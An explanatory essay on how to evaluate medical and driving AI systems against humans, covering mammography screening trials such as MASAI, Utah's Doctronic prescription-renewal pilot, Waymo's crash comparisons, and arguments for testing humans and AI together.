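The choice of cases can decide the result. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran a system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. This is a sensible way to test whether AI might catch some cancers that screening misses, but it can't show parity with radiologists. Screening had missed all 429 cancers, so the radiologists' score was zero before the test began.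 The sample also included no healthy women, so the system could not raise a false alarm.

Less extreme selection of cases can also affect the comparison. Researchers often measure accuracy as the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI alone scored 0.87 and radiologists 0.81 when the radiologists read mammograms for a study. When researchers used radiologists' decisions from real screening instead, AI only equalled them. Radiologists may do worse in studies because the mix of cases is unusual and no patient depends on their answers.

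Even real screening records are incomplete. A woman normally has a biopsy only if a radiologist calls her back, so a small cancer that the AI spots but the radiologists missed may look like a false alarm in the records.

In silent running, the system processes new cases as they arrive, and staff make their decisions without seeing its answers. This compares the system alone with the people who do the work, on the same cases. Testers can't pick convenient cases afterwards, but missing biopsies remain a problem. Staying silent is also hard to justify ethically if the system flags a likely tumour that the radiologists have missed.

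ScreenTrustCAD, a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, had a partial solution. Radiologists read each mammogram twice without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a threshold set in advance, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither reading had flagged it. Humans therefore reviewed the AI's alarms and made the decision themselves. Some cancers could still go unconfirmed, because they might dismiss a correct alarm.

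### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned women in Sweden's screening programme to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also use the AI's output in their decisions.

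In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial compared one or two radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it. Random assignment makes it likely that any large difference comes from the new way of reading, but it can't separate the AI's contribution from the radiologists'.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard reading, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The difference in detection narrowly missed statistical significance (P = .052), so the researchers claimed only that detection had not declined.

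The later results are better. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports a trial in which detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Two non-randomized studies also found that detection was higher with AI, by 17% and 18%.

Detecting more cancers isn't always better, because some would never have caused harm. That is why the latest results, on interval cancers, matter. The AI group had 12% fewer of them. The difference was not significant, but the trial was designed to show non-inferiority, not an improvement. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

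MASAI is strong evidence that, in a programme like Sweden's, radiologists with this system can match two radiologists without it. It doesn't show that a clinic could do without radiologists. MASAI could remove the second radiologist from most readings because the first still read every mammogram. A trial without radiologists would need a group of women whose mammograms no person read, which would be unethical without good reason to expect that those women would be no worse off.

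### What human review hides

Trials with human sign-off usually report how often reviewers overrule the system and how many errors remain afterwards. Neither figure is the system's own error rate. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers correct 30 of those errors but also change 10 right answers to wrong ones. The trial would then report 40 overrulings and 30 remaining errors, although the system made 50 errors.

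| | Cases | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The system's errors before review | 50 | 5% |
| Answers that reviewers change (30 + 10) | 40 | 4% |
| Errors after review (50 − 30 + 10) | 30 | 3% |

The system's true error rate is 5%. Estimating it from the override rate would give 4%, and from the final results alone, 3%.

The published override rate and final error rate are compatible with a system that errs in anywhere from 1% to 7% of cases. If all 40 changes were corrections, the system must have made 70 errors, because 30 remain. If only 10 were corrections and the reviewers introduced errors with the other 30, the system made 10 errors.

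To find the true rate, testers have to save the system's answers before anyone reviews them, then ask independent experts to judge a random sample of all the cases. The sample must include cases that reviewers left alone, since 20 of the system's 50 errors are among them. Testers also need to know how often people make errors without AI. If doctors alone would have made 20 errors, the reviewed system is worse than they are, even though review improved it.

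### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Its first medical pilot, announced in January 2026, lets a system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. According to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story, state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene.

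The patient proves their identity and photographs the old prescription or the bottle. The system checks the details against a prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list had about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, blood thinners and contraceptives.

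The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) published the contract as a *Draft Agreement*, although both sides had signed it. The contract reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks every renewal after it goes there. From then on, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

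The office has since tightened the first step. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move on. Without this change, success with common blood-pressure pills could have ended advance checks on blood thinners. The office also removed two drugs from the list.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, who considered this appropriate 69% of the time and overly cautious 31% of the time. Overall, the first reviewer agreed with the system in about 85% of cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69).

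A higher figure, 97%, is the share of recommended renewals that either the first or a second doctor considered appropriate. The second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the system's score. A fair check would also send the second doctor some of the renewals that the first had accepted. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review.

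The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about dizziness, or the patient forgot to mention a new medicine, the reviewer might see nothing wrong. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, which would let reviewers check the patient's answers against it.

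The published results don't compare the system with doctors doing the same work. Doctronic notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient, so their usual renewals might not reach 91% agreement either. To find out, testers could mix doctors' renewals with the system's and ask reviewers to judge them without knowing which was which.

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, which tested the system's recommendations under full human review. The system had not yet renewed a prescription by itself. The first term ran until October 2026, and the office could choose to extend it.

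A waiver removes a legal obstacle, but the ethical limits remain. Patients have to know they are dealing with AI, and the contract requires Doctronic to tell them. The office also says it is less willing to test uses in which a wrong answer would do great or irreversible harm, but there is dispute over whether it drew the line in the right place. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

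Utah seems to have learned from this. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a newer pilot in which a system from Nolla Health chooses among eight acne creams and gels for new patients. The company met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and the board will choose a physician to oversee the reviews. That should make the results more credible than those from reviews by a company's own doctors.

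### Waymo and human drivers

Driverless taxis can provide evidence unavailable from MASAI or the first phase of Utah's pilot, because the law lets them carry passengers in some American cities with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the largest American operator, compares its crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same areas. In a 2025 analysis of 56.7 million driverless miles, the company reported 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The data end in January 2025, and Waymo has driven many more miles since.

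The human figure is an average for everyone who drives on comparable roads, including people who are drunk, tired or new to driving. That is the right comparison for a city that wants fewer crashes. Showing that Waymo drives better than a careful, sober driver would require comparing it with such drivers, and its advantage would probably be smaller.

Crashes are also difficult to count fairly. Waymo has to report even minor ones to the federal regulator, whereas human drivers often don't report a scrape, so the comparison is more reliable for serious crashes, but these are rarer. Waymo also chooses where it operates and can suspend its service in bad weather. Adjusting for location removes only some of this advantage.

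Waymo's system does the driving, but remote staff can send advice to a car in an ambiguous situation. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, noting that operators monitor the fleets and human drivers share the road. Waymo's results therefore reflect both the driving system and the company that supports it.

Comparing cities that allow driverless taxis with cities that don't would answer the broader question of how allowing them affects overall road safety. Suppose serious crashes fall from 100 to 90 a year in a city that allows the taxis and from 100 to 94 in a similar city that doesn't. The estimated effect is four fewer crashes a year, because six of the ten would probably have been avoided anyway. This estimate includes indirect effects, such as people taking a taxi instead of driving home drunk.

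This design is weak because the cities may differ in other ways. Companies prefer places with wide roads and good weather, and the city that allows driverless taxis might also have lowered its speed limits that year. Researchers can't ethically choose at random which cities lose a legal protection, so they have to rely on governments' choices. Pedestrians also never agreed to take part, which is a reason to demand good evidence before the first driverless trip.

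### What a successful pilot can settle

A successful pilot shows that the system works on cases like those in the pilot. It can reduce uncertainty about which work AI can do, but usually by less than the headline suggests. Utah's results cover people who were willing to use an app and already had a prescription, and the system could pass difficult cases to a doctor. The 91% agreement therefore applies to the cases the system approved, and is weak evidence of how well it would handle the rest.

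Detecting rare harms takes far more cases than most pilots have. Even if the first 1,250 renewals contained no serious error, the true rate could be about one in 400.

The last phase of review would do little to fill this gap. Suppose the system makes ten serious errors in 10,000 renewals. A random check of 5% of the renewals has a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a check of 10% has a 65% chance. Doctronic must also report any harm it learns of, but it may never hear about a patient who goes to an emergency department.

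After about three months, the state reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. This is mildly reassuring, but a doctor was authorising every prescription at the time. The state also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

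Driving has the same problem on a larger scale. American drivers cause roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, or an average of less than one in the 56.7 million miles that Waymo analysed. A fleet would have to drive about 230 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common.

Legislators and courts have to decide who is liable for injuries, and a good safety record doesn't settle that. Utah's contract leaves injured patients free to sue, and the office says that every renewal carries a licensed physician's name and that the licensing standards for the professionals involved are "untouched". But under the contract, the state's licensing division agrees not to enforce several conduct rules against a physician whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, so the name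 may provide less accountability than patients assume. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the Stanford scholar Michelle Mello considers the contract unclear about who is responsible for injuries. No court will have to resolve this unless a patient is hurt during the pilot.

The system may also change during the test. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had found some of its escalations too cautious. The tuned system would approve cases that the old one passed to a doctor, which are likely to be harder. The 91% figure doesn't cover those cases, so the new version would need another period of full review.

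Long trials face this problem even if the developer doesn't change the version being tested. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the older one. It did no better on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). A clinic that buys the newer version will probably do at least as well as MASAI, but the trial didn't test that version. Regulators could let a developer make small updates after a check on past cases and require a new trial for larger ones, as long as they define "small" beforehand.

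### Evaluating people and AI together

Kulveit and colleagues think that AI researchers rely too much on contests between a system and a person. They argue that benchmarks influence what developers build, so tests of AI working alone encourage systems that replace people. Such tests also give little credit for asking a good question or admitting uncertainty, which a colleague would value. They propose instead measuring how much better people do with the system than without it.

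The AI system that is most accurate on its own isn't always the best one for people to work with. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make the human-AI team less effective, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong. Suppose system A makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases, but they look plausible and reviewers catch only 10, leaving 30. System B makes 60 errors in the same 1,000 cases, but most are obvious and reviewers catch 40, leaving 20. A hospital that must have a doctor check every case should choose B, even though A is more accurate without review.

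Where the law requires a person, there is a strong argument for testing the human and the AI together, since patients will be treated by the team. But joint tests cost more, and their results depend on who takes part. A reviewer experienced with AI may catch errors that a beginner would miss. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using simulated people for early tests, but they acknowledge that simulations probably understate tiredness and bias, and they want tests with real participants before deployment.

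The system's own error rate still matters, partly because reviewers don't always pay attention. If a busy doctor starts approving everything without reading it, errors at the hospital that chose B rise from 20 per 1,000 cases to 60, while with A they would have risen from 30 to 40. A short trial with keen volunteers is unlikely to reveal this. Regulators also need the system's own rate before they reduce review, as Utah plans to do, because the team's results can't show how the system will perform without the doctor.

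Kulveit and colleagues want to keep testing AI on its own, and they agree that self-driving cars need such tests. Their proposed experiment on software repairs would compare people working alone, AI working alone, and two ways of working together. It would also test people's unaided skill before and after, to see whether working with AI had changed it.

In medicine, letting AI handle cases alone would often be unethical, but testers can get much of the same information without doing so. They can randomly assign cases to doctors with or without AI, save the AI's first answer before a doctor sees it, and have independent experts judge a sample from both groups. This would give separate error rates for doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone.

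The method works best when everyone judges the same evidence, such as a mammogram. In Utah the system also conducts the interview, so its saved answer may be wrong because it never asked a necessary question. Testers would need to have a doctor interview a sample of the same patients without seeing the system's notes, then compare the information from the two interviews.
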